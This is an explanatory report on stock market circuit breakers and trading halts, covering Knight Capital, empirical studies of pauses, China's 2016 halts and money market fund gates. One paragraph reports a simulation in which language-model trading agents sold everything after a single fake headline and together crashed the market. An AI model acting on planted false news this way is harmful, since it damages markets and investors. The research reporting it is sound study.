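People noticed the trouble early but had no pause to work out what was wrong. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within a second. That limit may have been too tight for a firm of Knight's size, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in about 80 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so the idea was familiar.

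### Stopping a market and stopping a firm

Limit up-limit down is a venue-level stop, which applies to everyone trading a share, whoever caused the problem. A firm-level stop cuts off one company's orders and leaves everyone else trading. A firm-level stop would have suited Knight much better. An exchange can see that a price is moving strangely, but it cannot see one firm's total position across 154 stocks and many exchanges, which Knight could have measured directly.

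US regulators already required such controls under the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have systems that block orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the firm or a customer, are clearly wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

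Most of the rule had applied to Knight for over a year when the fault occurred. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them good enough, but they had mainly listed existing controls and checked that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if the order router failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC (2013) case, the first under the rule. The $460 million it had already lost gave other firms a far stronger reason to check their own systems than the penalty did.

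The flash crash showed a drawback of firm-level stops that Knight's case does not. Many firms' internal limits protected those firms as intended, but the market lost its buyers as a result. A firm's own stop is most useful when that firm caused the trouble. When a shock hits every firm, separate stops can make the market worse, and a shared pause is more likely to help.

A simulation of trading by AI agents suggests another reason for having both. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested three language models and found that each sold its whole position after reading one fake headline. They then simulated a market with up to several hundred agents that behaved the same way. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run, yet the limit up-limit down pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs. All the agents' orders arrived within one decision cycle,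 which may be too quick for a rule that waits 15 seconds. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the language model prevented the crashes. None of the 15 published designs they reviewed described a halt that could act without waiting for the model. These results depend on how the simulated market works and on the agents all selling at once, but Knight's router failed because it lacked the same kind of control.

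### Price bands for overnight trading

Limit up-limit down was built for the regular trading day, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. The major US exchanges scheduled overnight trading to begin late on Sunday 6 December 2026, mainly to serve investors overseas, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. with 20 percent price limits. Some smaller platforms had already traded overnight for about three years.

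The exchanges argued that sudden price moves like those of the flash crash may be even more likely at night. Fewer people trade then, so a modest order can move a price a long way. People also need longer to decide, because the person responsible may first have to wake up. A five-minute pause at 3 a.m. would give computers time to send new orders, but might end before anyone at the company or its main investors heard about it.

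A moving reference price also works less well at night, since it may rest on only a few trades. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), based on a poll of the exchange's members, suggests moving reference prices may suit only a handful of heavily traded shares. Pauses might be useful for those shares, because the auction afterwards could set a new reference price.

Fixed limits are simpler and postpone large price changes until more people are awake, but the price can become stale. Suppose a share closes at $50, with a 20 percent limit, and at 10 p.m. the company announces a loss that makes the share worth about $30. No one may trade below $40, so owners who want to sell cannot find an informed buyer, and anyone who buys at $40 without having seen the news pays about $10 too much. Speakers at an SEC meeting in September 2026 raised this concern (Clancy, 2026, *Limit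 band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

The exchanges will introduce the bands in two phases. According to their filing under the LULD Plan, they will collect data on overnight trading in the first phase and then use it to propose new protections. The SEC received no public comments on the proposal and approved it. Working in phases is a sensible way to correct initial limits that turn out to be poorly set, as long as nothing serious goes wrong during the first phase, when the exchanges know least about how overnight markets behave.

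## Do trading halts calm markets?

Trading halts don't reliably calm markets, if calm means that prices move less afterwards. Of two detailed studies of single-share pauses, one found that prices on the US exchange Nasdaq were about twice as volatile after a pause as they would otherwise have been, while the other found that pauses in Tokyo made prices steadier. Both found that pauses help traders settle on a price. Market-wide halts have happened on too few days to support firm conclusions, and none of the main studies measured whether people used the time to make better decisions.

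### The case for a halt

The best-known theoretical argument for halts concerns buyers who stay away because they don't know what price they will pay. Greenwald and Stein (1991) used two models in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* to show how this can turn a wave of selling into a crash.

A buyer who places a market order accepts whatever price is available when the order arrives. A buyer who places a limit order sets a maximum price in advance, without knowing how many others are selling or why. Suppose a buyer thinks a share is worth $50 and sees it trading at $46. In a fast market, a market order might go through at $46 or at $52. A limit order at $47 caps the price, but it may go through because someone with worse news is selling. The buyer may reasonably wait, and if many others do the same, the price can fall much further than the news justifies.

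Transactional risk is this uncertainty about the price at which an order will trade. It rises sharply when a very large number of orders arrive, so buyers hold back just when sellers most need them. During a halt, orders can gather before any of them trade. If the exchange publishes the price that the waiting orders imply, the investor can see that it is, say, $44 and decide whether that is cheap. Greenwald and Stein, quoted in the Government Office for Science review, thought a circuit breaker should aim to "stimulate value-buyer responsiveness". Value buyers look for cheap shares, and the 1988 task force had also hoped that halts would attract them. If this argument is right, buy orders should arrive during a halt, and researchers can check whether they do.

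The economist Eugene Fama objected in 1989 that a halt may only delay an inevitable price change. He also questioned whether lower volatility is a sensible goal, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a review for the UK government by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. If prices jump because people have good reason to change their minds about what companies are worth, the jump does no harm in itself.

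Fama's objection shows that "calm" is a poor measure of success, because prices can be less volatile but also less accurate. Suppose bad news cuts the value of a share from $50 to $40. If the price drops to $40 at once, the market is briefly very volatile, but the price is right from then on. If the price drifts down over two days, the market looks calmer, but everyone who buys at $45 on the way pays too much.

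A halt can give people time to act without calming the market. A fund manager might use the pause to discover that a company is in serious trouble, then sell as soon as trading resumes. The halt would have given the manager time to decide, but the sale would increase volatility.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

US markets triggered their circuit breakers on 23 July 1990, and the next day's *Wall Street Journal* reported that the mechanisms had passed their toughest test of the year. James Moser, writing for the Chicago Fed later that year, noted that newspapers apparently called them a success because the Dow rose 60 points afterwards. But the Dow might have risen without the circuit breakers.

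Days with trading halts will look worse than ordinary days whatever the halts do, because halts happen only when prices are already moving violently. Comparing the minutes before and after a halt tends to make halts seem more calming than they are, because a less extreme moment usually follows an extreme one. The ideal comparison would be with the same day without the halt, which nobody can observe.

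In a 1994 study, Lee, Ready and Seguin matched halts in individual New York shares with "pseudo halts", moments when the same share had moved by a similar amount but kept trading. Subrahmanyam's review reports that volume was higher for three days after real halts than after pseudo halts, and volatility was higher for one day. However, exchange officials called the real halts at their own discretion, often because important news was coming, so bigger news rather than the halts themselves may explain the difference.

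Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because an experimenter can run the same market with and without a halt. In 2001, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman compared a temporary halt, a closure for the rest of the trading period and no interruption. Ackert wrote in the Government Office for Science review that halts did not affect how far prices strayed from their expected level, although participants traded faster when a halt was near. However, a laboratory market is unlikely to reproduce jammed order systems or banks withdrawing credit, which were among the main reasons for having halts.

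### What traders did during the 1997 halt

*Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2000) studied the first use of the US market-wide halt, on 27 October 1997. It reconstructed the order books of 100 New York shares at half-hour intervals and compared them with those from the same days of the week in July and September.

Goldstein and Kavajecz also used the near miss at 1:59 p.m. that day. They compared the half-hour before it with the half-hour before the real halt and with an earlier half-hour when the trigger was still far away. The comparisons help separate the effect of an approaching halt from that of falling prices. They found some signs that traders hurried to get out, but could not clearly distinguish these from the ordinary activity of a falling market.

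During the 30-minute halt, the buyers Greenwald and Stein predicted mostly did not appear. Traders placed and cancelled far fewer orders than in comparable periods, and they cancelled more than they placed. The number of stocks with no limit orders to buy rose from 4 to 15 out of 100. Limit orders to buy fell only slightly, from an average of about 109,100 shares per stock to 107,200, so most traders seem to have waited. The new buy orders were closer to the current price than the cancelled ones, which may have given prices a little more support at first but less if they fell further.

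The larger withdrawal came the next day. The gap between the best limit orders to buy and to sell averaged $0.75 on Monday and $2.90 on Tuesday. Many of Monday's orders had expired at the close, and traders did not replace them. Customers didn't face the full gap because specialists, the dealers the New York exchange required to keep trading orderly, still quoted buying and selling prices about $0.25 apart, possibly with help from brokers on the trading floor. A market that relies entirely on an electronic order book might not have had that protection.

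Goldstein and Kavajecz could not tell whether traders stayed away on Tuesday because of the crash or because they feared another halt. They also could not tell whether traders knew that the exchange was accepting orders during the halt. If many did not know, the episode is weak evidence of how traders would use a pause they understood.

Earlier evidence from Israel is more favourable to halts. In *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993), Lauterbach and Ben-Zion studied the Tel Aviv exchange during the October 1987 crash. They found that halts reduced the initial loss and the imbalance between buy and sell orders at the next day's opening, but did not affect prices in the longer run. This is roughly what a halt should do during a real fall in value, since the price has to adjust eventually but need not overshoot.

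### Pauses in single shares

Pauses in single shares happen often enough for statistical comparisons. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) studied the five-minute pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash. From 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, they selected 195 with enough trading before and after to measure. They compared these with 1,755 sharp price moves in the same shares from January 2009 to May 2010, before the rule existed.

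They measured how much volatility had changed since an hour before each pause, then subtracted the corresponding change for the moves without a pause. For example, if volatility rose by 250 points around pauses and by 100 points around the other moves, they would attribute the remaining 150 points to the pause rule.

By this measure, volatility after a pause was about twice what it would have been without the rule, and it stayed high for about 30 minutes. The gap between buying and selling prices was about 20 percent wider for the next hour. Some of the disturbance began before trading stopped, apparently because traders anticipated the pause.

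Traders nevertheless used the pauses to place new orders against the direction of the price move, and more than half of all orders placed during a pause were still there when it ended. The price implied by the waiting orders settled soon after the pause began, which suggests that much of the adjustment took far less than five minutes. The pattern was clearer after rises than after falls, when prices tended to slip again as trading resumed. In the published version, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) concluded that pauses improve the search for the right price while they last but "cause extra volatility" afterwards.

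Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached a more favourable conclusion from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They made use of the exchange's rules, which set the limits for a pause in yen rather than as a percentage. Suppose the limit is 30 yen for every share priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen. If orders at the opening imply a fall of 2.5 percent, a 1,500-yen share would fall by 37.5 yen and pause, while a 1,000-yen share would fall by 25 yen and open normally. Whether a share pauses therefore depends partly on its price, which should have little to do with how turbulent its trading would otherwise be. Comparing such shares gives an estimate of the effect of the pause itself.

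In Tokyo the order book stays open during a pause, and the exchange widens the permitted range every three minutes until the waiting orders can trade within it. On 13 March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, nearly all the shares in the study paused at the opening. At 9:00 a.m. the orders for Toyota implied a price of 5,850 yen, well below the permitted range. New orders raised that price while the exchange widened the range, and Toyota opened nine minutes later at 5,926 yen. Greenwald and Stein's argument predicts this response.

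| | Nasdaq | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Hautsch and Horvath | Kasahara and Yamada |
| Shares | 166 actively traded shares | The 500 most valuable companies each year |
| Period | 2010 to 2014 | 2014 to 2021 |
| Usual moment of a pause | After a fast move during the day | At the morning opening |
| Length | 5 minutes | 3 minutes at the median, and may end early |
| Comparison | Similar moves before the rule existed | Shares at different distances from the limit |
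| Volatility afterwards | Higher | Lower |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | Wider | Narrower |
| Search for the right price | Better | Better |

Kasahara and Yamada argue that the difference may come from comparing different periods, because high-frequency trading and the mix of traders could have changed after 2010. The Nasdaq comparison also uses mismatched thresholds. Until at least April 2013, a US share paused only after a 10 percent move, but the comparison group includes moves of just over 5 percent. If the paused shares moved further than the others, they would probably have been more volatile afterwards even without a pause.

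The two studies also differ in whether they capture any harm that comes from traders expecting a pause. Hautsch and Horvath's comparison includes that harm. In the Tokyo comparison, every share trades under the same rule, so the harm affects both groups and cancels out. The prospect of a pause may unsettle trading while the pause itself helps.

The Tokyo evidence seems stronger on the narrower question of what a pause does once a price has moved, but it is less reassuring about a crisis. Tokyo's limits are typically only 1.5 to 3 percent from the reference price, so many of the pauses deal with modest imbalances at the opening. Kasahara and Yamada found the largest benefits for less frequently traded shares. The benefits were much smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling, and those are the conditions in which a market-wide halt has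 to work.

A pause in one share may also help others. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, concluded that a halt may not improve trading in the halted share but can keep poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares in a falling market. Hautsch and Horvath's results are consistent with this, since paused shares moved less closely with the rest of the market afterwards. Studies of only the paused share would miss any such benefit.

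Other European evidence is mixed. Hautsch and Horvath cite a study that found pauses on the German trading system Xetra reduced uncertainty about prices. Kasahara and Yamada describe research that found trading conditions on the Spanish exchange stayed unstable after pauses and took about 90 minutes to return to normal. The Spanish researchers had no suitable comparison and did not claim that the pauses caused the instability.

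Subrahmanyam's review, written before these Nasdaq, Tokyo and London studies, found no "consistently compelling and solid evidence" that halts or price limits reduce volatility or improve prices. That conclusion still looks right for volatility but now seems too negative about prices, at least for short pauses that keep the order book open.

### The four halts of March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in eight trading days, after more than 22 years without a halt. The fullest account is the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the SEC requested. The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so its members and advisers were reviewing a rule they ran or traded under.

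| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Falls are for the S&P 500, measured from the previous close.

Before the first halt, news about the pandemic worsened while the price of oil fell by as much as 30 percent. The second halt followed the declaration of a pandemic. The third came the morning after the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero. It began one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. On those three days, S&P 500 futures had already reached their overnight limit, so traders had some warning. On the day of the fourth halt, prices instead rose at the opening and then fell gradually from about 10:45 a.m.

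The index recovered at first after the halts on 9 and 12 March, but on all four days it later fell below the level at which trading had stopped. It never fell 13 percent, the threshold for a second halt. On 11 March it fell by as much as 6.07 percent and then stopped falling without any halt, so a recovery after a halt need not be due to the halt.

The working group concluded that the halts had probably calmed the market, as intended, and had done no damage. Its main evidence was that second-to-second movements in quoted prices subsided quickly after trading resumed. The group wrote in its conclusion that these movements returned to about their level in January 2020, before the turmoil, but its detailed results show this only for exchange-traded funds and similar products. Ordinary shares settled at the higher level typical of other turbulent days that spring.

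The larger weakness is that the group had no good estimate of what would have happened without a halt. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, and the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day, so some of the decline in volatility would probably have occurred anyway.

The evidence that buyers and sellers came back is stronger. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as the opening auctions in January. Firms trading on their own account, a rough indicator of market makers, also took a larger share of the reopening auction with each halt, except on 18 March. The halts evidently did not drive traders away, though the 1997 halt may have.

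After the reopenings, more individual shares paused for rising too fast than for falling too fast. The working group attributed this to shares rebounding from their large falls at the opening. It also acknowledged that many such pauses could mean the market had reopened before prices had properly adjusted. The pauses were most common on 16 March, when few shares had traded before the halt.

The World Federation of Exchanges also studied the four halts. In an announcement carried by DerivSource, it reported that, on average, share prices stabilised and became more informative after trading resumed, and that selling pressure eased. The federation represents exchanges, so it too has an interest in the result.

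### Whether people used the time

Connault (2020), in an analysis for the exchange IEX, found that the halt on 9 March came more than four minutes late. The S&P 500 index uses the previous closing price for any share that has not yet traded that day, and many New York shares were slow to open. A fund that tracks the index was already down 7 percent in trading before the opening, at about 9:10 a.m. With current prices for every share, the halt would have begun at 9:30:01. Detection (D in the time condition) therefore took more than four minutes longer than it had to. Out-of-date prices had also distorted the indexes in October 1987.

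Traders added new orders throughout the 15-minute halt, unlike in 1997. Most of that activity could have come from computers, which don't need 15 minutes to prepare for an auction. Connault saw some possible signs of human decisions, such as moments when many orders disappeared together with no other apparent market activity. He thought traders were best placed to say whether a 15-minute halt was useful.

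During the halt, the consolidated data feed, which combines prices from all the exchanges, carried almost no updates. Only traders who subscribed to the exchanges' own feeds could watch orders arrive. People who relied on the consolidated feed had time to read the news and think, but could not see what other traders were now willing to pay.

Some people spent part of the halt working out how it operated. Members of the MWCB Working Group recalled uncertainty on the first day because exchanges had different rules for placing and cancelling orders. Experience soon reduced the confusion, and shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, though by then every share had already been trading that day. The group recommended that more firms join a yearly test in which they receive the halt messages and send orders for the reopening. Such rehearsals shorten the time people need (U) without lengthening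 the pause.

A trader may be able to review a list of orders during a fifteen-minute halt, but the larger policy decisions that month took days. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates on a Sunday, when the market was closed. On Tuesday 17 March it announced support for short-term lending, and the government backed direct payments to individuals. The index rose 6 percent that day. The next day, the market fell far enough to trigger another halt.

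The working group kept the halt at 15 minutes, partly because the Chicago exchange had just changed its rules to reopen futures five minutes before shares, and the group did not want to change the halt's length at the same time.

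## When does the prospect of a pause make a crisis worse?

The prospect of a pause makes a crisis worse when people expect it and would rather get out early than be caught in it. Each early exit brings the pause closer, which gives the next person more reason to leave. China's stock market halts of January 2016 are the best-known example, although a US rule for money market funds shows the mechanism more clearly. A pause can also do harm by covering only some traded assets, as happened in the US on 24 August 2015.

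### One trader's choice

Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6.5 percent at 11 a.m., and trading halts at 7 percent. A fund manager had planned to sell $1 million of shares that afternoon to make a payment in the evening. Selling now, in a thin market, would cost her $5,000 more than waiting. But if a halt kept her from selling in time, she would have to borrow the money quickly, which would cost $25,000. She should sell now if she thinks the chance of being shut out is more than 5,000/25,000, or 20 percent. She would probably wait if the index were down only 3 percent, but at 6.5 percent she may sell now.

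Her sale pushes the index slightly closer to the 7 percent threshold, which raises the risk for everyone else who planned to sell later. If enough people in her position sell, they can cause the halt they fear. Prices tend to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders fear being locked in, which is called the magnet effect.

The length of the halt matters a great deal. A 15-minute halt at 11 a.m. would probably not make her miss an evening payment, but a closure for the rest of the day would.

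### Subrahmanyam's argument

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, set out the standard form of the argument that a possible halt can make a crisis worse. His model has two trading periods and some people who must trade for reasons unrelated to what a share is worth, such as needing cash. Without a halt rule, they split their orders between the two periods. If a halt might cancel the second period, they move trades into the first, even though they get a worse price. The price therefore moves further in the first period, which makes the halt more likely.

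He also considered a halt that stops trading in a large market and a smaller one at the same time. Traders still move to the smaller market beforehand, so prices become steadier in the large market and more variable in the small one.

Some traders may react in the opposite way. Subrahmanyam's later review, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, describes investors with private information who worry that one large order will set off the halt, so they place smaller orders. Market makers then run a greater risk of losing money on small orders, so they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices for everyone who places them. This raises trading costs for small investors even if no halt ever happens.

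### An optimist and a pessimist

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled investors who choose how much to trade rather than having to trade a fixed amount. In their model, the threat of a halt disturbs prices even though nobody panics or has private information.

The model has two kinds of investor, who disagree about how fast the market's value will grow. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares. This is safe while the market is open, because the optimist can keep the debt under control by selling some shares whenever the price falls. The market price is an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

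The optimist can't adjust their holdings while the market is closed. An investor with debts could be ruined before trading resumes, so the optimist has to repay everything before the close. The pessimist is the only other investor and so the only possible buyer for the shares the optimist sells. The price therefore drops to what the pessimist thinks the shares are worth, however little of the market's wealth the pessimist has.

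For example, suppose optimists own 90 percent of the wealth and value the market at 100, while pessimists value it at 98. The price is about 99.8 while trading is open and 98 when it closes, a fall of 1.8 percent without any news. If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the price would start at about 99 and fall by only 1 percent. This is why, in the model, a halt rule can do more damage when there are few pessimists.

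Investors won't pay 99.8 if they expect the price to be 98 in a few minutes, so the fall begins before the halt. Near the threshold, bad news lowers prices both by reducing what the market is worth and by making a halt more likely. Prices therefore become more volatile as they approach the threshold.

In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) calculated the size of this effect for a market with a normal daily volatility of 3 percent and a halt threshold of 5 percent. Without a halt rule, volatility never rose much above 3.2 percent. With one, volatility at the threshold reached 6 percent if the market got there a quarter of the way through the day, but only 4.5 percent if it got there three-quarters of the way through, because the closure would be shorter.

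The halt rule had some benefits even in this model. It made very large price swings within a day rarer, though it made medium-sized ones more common, and a closure stopped people with mistaken beliefs from betting more money on those beliefs. According to the abstract of a later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt rule can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

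In the model, a halt lasts until the end of the day, so the results apply better to China's rule than to a 15-minute halt. The model also leaves out the jammed order systems and confusion about prices that halts are supposed to relieve. It is therefore a good account of the harm a halt can do, but it can't show whether the benefits outweigh that harm.

### Evidence for and against the effect

Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen and his co-authors tested the model on E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a halt, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume grew, and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the magnet effect, but a market that has fallen 6 percent on bad news would probably be volatile even without a halt rule.

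*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, offers a better comparison. It covers Chinese share-index futures during the four days when China had a market-wide halt and the ten trading days before it. With the rule in place, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index fell towards the threshold, but ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall did not increase. Jumps did not become more likely in the earlier period. Traders also wanted to trade more urgently near the threshold, while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same.

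This is some of the most direct evidence for a market-wide magnet effect, though it comes from only four days, two of them crash days. It may also explain why other studies disagree, since a study that looked only at trends and ordinary volatility would have found no effect.

An approaching pause can make buyers rush too. Shares in China have daily price ceilings as well as floors, and *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold.

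Older results are mixed. A study of US index futures in October 1989, described in Subrahmanyam's review, found some signs of a magnet effect before prices hit their limit on the 13th, but steadier prices before they hit it on the 26th. Jian and colleagues list several studies on each side, most of them about price limits on single shares. The effect seems to be real in some markets, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its size under a rule like the current US one.

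### China, January 2016

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, lost 45 percent of its value between June and August 2015. Regulators proposed a market-wide halt that September and announced the final rule in December. If the index rose or fell 5 percent from the previous close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, or moved 5 percent after 2:45 p.m., trading would stop for the day.

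The first halt was originally planned to last 30 minutes, but investors said in the consultation that this was too long, according to Wenhui Daily (2015). Some also doubted that China needed the rule, since individual shares already had daily price limits. The regulator answered that most of the country's investors were individuals with small holdings, and that a "cooling-off period" would protect them.

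The rule took effect on 1 January 2016, and the first trading day was Monday 4 January. By 1:12 p.m. the index had fallen 5 percent, and trading halted for 15 minutes. About six minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7 percent and the market closed.

The regulator defended the rule the next morning in a statement printed in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016), saying that the halt had helped to calm the market and that investors needed time to get used to it. On Thursday 7 January, the index fell 5 percent within 12 minutes of the opening. Trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, and the fall reached 7 percent about one minute later, for a total of roughly 13 minutes of trading.

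By then, share prices had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank. Close to midnight, the regulator suspended the rule. SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that the main Shanghai index rose almost 2 percent the next day.

The regulator's spokesman said that the rule was not the main reason for the slump, but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Both claims are plausible. Investors had another reason to sell, because a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. A rumour that these shareholders would sell more than a trillion shares had spread widely enough that the regulator denied it on 5 January. But Jian and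 colleagues point out that there was no major economic news that week.

The speed of the second fall is the best reason to think the rule made the crisis worse. After the first halt, an investor who wanted to sell knew that another 2 percent fall would shut the market until the next day, which on 7 January meant a wait of more than 23 hours. The first halt also gave everyone 15 minutes to notice this. The study *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts delayed the process of finding the right price and increased volatility.

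### 24 August 2015

An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Arbitrageurs normally keep the fund's price close to the value of its holdings, much as they keep index futures in line with shares. To do this safely, they need to know what the holdings are worth and be able to trade both the holdings and the fund.

On the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, after share prices had fallen sharply in Asia, safeguards against a disorderly opening delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange in nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds. The funds opened anyway, and many of their prices collapsed. Limit up-limit down, the rule that pauses trading in a single share when it reaches the edge of its price band, then stopped trading 1,278 times. Of those pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more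 than three each, according to SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that the SEC's chair said some of these products had traded far below the value of their holdings.

The pauses also slowed the recovery. On NYSE Arca, where many of the funds were listed, the auction after a pause could set a price only within a certain distance of the last price. The SEC found that these limits restricted how quickly funds could rebound, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

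Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 but it last traded at $35 before a pause, and both the auction and the price band allow moves of 10 percent. The fund reopens at $38.50. Buyers push it up to the new limit of $42.35, where it pauses for another five minutes. It then reopens at about $46.60, and only then can it trade at $50. It took two pauses to correct a price that was obviously wrong from the start.

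The prospect of these pauses probably also kept arbitrageurs away. A trader who buys a fund for less than its holdings are worth and sells the same shares that it holds makes a nearly safe profit if both trades go through. If a pause blocks the second trade, the trader is left with a large bet in a falling market.

Late openings cannot fully explain that morning's volatility, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index was extremely volatile even though shares listed on Nasdaq opened on schedule. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that a disproportionate share of single-share pauses and related events happens in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, when prices are least settled.

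Exchanges also handled the pauses differently, with some holding customers' orders until the fund reopened and others sending them back to brokers, according to ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*. ICI represents fund companies, so it had an interest in blaming the trading rules rather than the funds, but the heads of two exchange groups agreed with it.

### Money market funds

A money market fund invests in short-term debt and lets investors withdraw their money on any business day. Companies and households use these funds much like bank accounts, and by 2023 US funds held nearly $6 trillion. In a crisis, a fund may not be able to sell the debt it holds quickly enough to pay everyone who wants to leave.

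Rules adopted in 2014 gave many money market funds a kind of circuit breaker based on their weekly liquid assets, meaning cash and anything a fund could turn into cash within a week. If these fell below 30 percent of the fund's total assets, its board could temporarily block withdrawals (known as a gate) or charge departing investors a fee of up to 2 percent. Below 10 percent, the fund had to charge a 1 percent fee unless its board decided otherwise, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Adopts Further Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023).

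Here withdrawals themselves move the fund toward the trigger. Take a fund with $100 million, of which $35 million is liquid, that pays departing investors from its liquid assets. After withdrawals of $7.2 million, it has $27.8 million of liquid assets out of $92.8 million, which is just under 30 percent. An investor who expects that much money to leave this week should therefore leave today, even if the fund is sound. The threshold also discourages managers from using the cash that the fund keeps for emergencies. They can keep the ratio up by selling longer-term debt instead, but they may have to accept poor prices in the middle of a crisis.

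In March 2020 investors rushed to withdraw from money market funds before gates could stop them. Many wanted cash anyway because of the pandemic, so it is hard to say how much of the run the rule caused. The SEC nevertheless decided that the rule, which was meant to prevent runs, gave investors a reason to leave first, and in 2023 it abolished the gates and cut the link between fees and liquid assets. Halts serve the same purpose in securities markets, where *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes them as regulators' standard tool against runs.

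The replacement rules require funds to keep at least 50 percent of their assets in weekly liquid form, up from 30 percent, and 25 percent in daily liquid form, up from 10 percent (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023). Certain funds used by institutions must also charge a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of their assets, unless the cost of meeting those withdrawals is trivial (SEC, 2023).

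The fee makes investors who leave pay the cost of their withdrawals. They might still try to leave before the threshold for the fee is reached. But a fee is much less frightening than losing access to money needed for wages or rent, so it should give them less reason to run.

### Where activity goes

People still have reasons to sell during a pause. Someone who needs cash and can't sell one asset will sell another, so the selling pressure moves to similar assets that are still trading.

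Pausing trading in one market can shift selling to another that is still open. In October 1989, S&P 500 futures in Chicago hit their price limits while shares in New York kept trading. Subrahmanyam's review cites research by Moser that found New York's trading volume rose substantially, which may have made matters worse there. On 24 August 2015, investors who wanted to sell shares that had not opened for trading could instead sell funds that held them. Similarly, when a gate blocks withdrawals from one fund, a company may withdraw from a healthy one to pay its bills.

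China halted trading in shares and index futures together, so investors could not use the most obvious alternative, selling futures, while shares were halted. Prices in Hong Kong, where trading continued, had fallen 7 percent from the start of the year by 7 January. Some of that fall may have come from selling that the halts prevented on the mainland, but investors in Hong Kong were also reacting to the same news.

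The review points out that trading in a paused multinational can move abroad, to other companies in the same industry, or to dark pools, which are venues where institutions trade privately with one another. In these cases the pause does not meet the requirement that harm should stop while people decide. It may also make the problem harder to understand, because officials are watching the market that has stopped. However, Brugler and Linton found that halts in single shares in London helped to keep trouble from spreading.

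### Changing the design

Wider spacing between thresholds gives people less reason to rush after the first halt. The few cases so far fit this idea.

| Date | Thresholds | From reopening to second threshold | Effect of second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997, US | 4.5% and 7.1% | 24 minutes | Market closed for the day |
| 4 January 2016, China | 5% and 7% | About 6 minutes | Market closed for the day |
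| 7 January 2016, China | 5% and 7% | About 1 minute | Market closed for the day |
| Four days in March 2020, US | 7% and 13% | Never reached | Would have been another 15-minute halt |

The 2020 US rule had shorter halts and wider spacing. Both changes should weaken the magnet effect, so the table can't separate their effects.

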